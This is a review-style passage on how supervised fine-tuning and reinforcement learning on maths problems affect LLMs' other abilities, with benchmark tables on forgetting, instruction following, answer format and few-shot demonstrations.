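Tang and colleagues' specialist models all came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares SFT with reinforcement learning (RL) across more than 20 public models. Its transferability index divides a model's average relative change on other tests by its average relative change on maths tests. On tests that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models in the main comparison had a negative index, meaning they got worse as their maths improved. Four of the five RL models had a positive index.

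The sign of the index is more informative than its size, because a low starting score makes relative changes very large. One SFT model scored +741.5 on other reasoning tests, compared with +79.6 for its RL counterpart, almost entirely because the SFT model's ACPBench score had risen from 10.7% to 69.3%. Most of the SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, while the RL models started from pretrained ones, which had less instruction-following ability to lose.

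Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 maths problems, using either SFT on solutions by a larger Qwen model or RL that rewarded correct answers. Cheng, Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same collection of problems in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026). The table gives scores in per cent for both experiments. The SFT scores are for models trained on long reasoning.

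| Test | Start, 2025 | SFT, 2025 | RL, 2025 | Start, 2026 | SFT, 2026 | RL, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 |
| HaluEval (spotting false content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 29.1 |
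| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 63.5 |

In both experiments, the gains from SFT carried over to science questions, but SFT lowered scores in programming and instruction following. RL did less damage, but in the repeat it still did some and taught the model much less maths than SFT did. With Gemma-3-12B-IT, SFT lowered the score on every test outside maths. Cheng, Huang and colleagues think this is because the solutions came from a Qwen model, whose reasoning was less like Gemma's. That fits the on-policy explanation of forgetting.

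Other results also make RL's advantage look less general. Ren and colleagues trained the same starting model with SFT and with RL, using the same problems and number of updates but different total amounts of computation. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and the results on general abilities were mixed. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced MathIF, found that both methods often made models worse at following instructions, especially in long answers.

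Tang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the average IFEval score of 11 models barely changed after RL, from 42.8% to 42.6%. But the starting models had already been tuned on long reasoning, so they may have lost much of their ability to follow instructions before RL began.

The quality of the solutions matters too. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base separately on two sets of short solutions to the same maths problems. The model's IFEval score was 64.2% before training. It fell to 52.8% with human-written solutions of mixed quality, but rose to 71.7% with solutions written by a larger Qwen model and checked for correct answers. Both runs used SFT on off-policy data, so the training method alone can't explain the difference.

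### How much of the loss is format

Seven of Tang and colleagues' 11 general measures check whether the model followed an instruction, used the right language or avoided certain phrases. One of them, based on the multilingual maths set MGSM, checks only whether the word for "answer" is in the right language, not whether the maths is correct. These seven fell by an average of 40.2 points, while the other four, which score the content of answers about reading passages and planning problems, fell by 20.8. Some of the loss on those four may also come from very long answers that never reached a conclusion.

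Huan and colleagues' results show how much the form of an answer can affect scores. The official instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. It scored 42.9% on IFEval with reasoning on and 90.5% with it off. On HaluEval, it scored 5.5% with reasoning on and 70.7% with it off. Both modes use the same weights, so forgetting can't explain the differences. The SFT model, which had supposedly suffered from forgetting, scored 42.3% on IFEval, about the same as the official model with reasoning on.

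One of their prompts shows how this can happen. It asks for a resignation email and forbids the model to write anything before repeating the request. The SFT model broke this rule by first writing out its reasoning about the task, and then repeated itself for more than 3,000 tokens. The RL model repeated the request and wrote the email.

Long reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though. Huan and colleagues also tuned a model on solutions without long reasoning, and it scored just 41.4% on IFEval and 3.3% on HaluEval.

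The repeat experiment is a better test because it scored two multiple-choice sets by the probabilities the model gave to the answers, so the model's writing style could not affect the result. After SFT, Qwen's score on HEAD-QA, a set of medical exam questions, went from 36.1% to 36.4%, and its MC-TACO score rose by nearly 17 points. Gemma lost 4.9 and 9.1 points on these sets, far less than the 61 points it lost on HaluEval, where its score fell to zero. Much of the apparent forgetting was therefore probably a failure to answer in a usable form, but Gemma, at least, also got worse at identifying correct answers.

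### Demonstrations and reasoning models

These comparisons mainly measure instruction following and general tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about few-shot performance. *From Harm to Help* (2025) tested it more directly by running reasoning models on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond with and without worked examples in the prompt. The examples lowered accuracy for every model on both tests, and accuracy fell further as more were added. Unfamiliar formatting is an unlikely cause, because the same happened even to models that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and then given examples in the same style.

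By contrast, *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) tested large numbers of worked examples and found that adding more helped mainly models built for reasoning and gave unstable results with others. So training on long reasoning does not always make a model worse at using demonstrations, and it may help when there are many of them. Both papers compare prompts for a given model. To find out what the training itself changed, researchers would have to give both models in pairs like Tang and colleagues' the same demonstrations and compare the gains.
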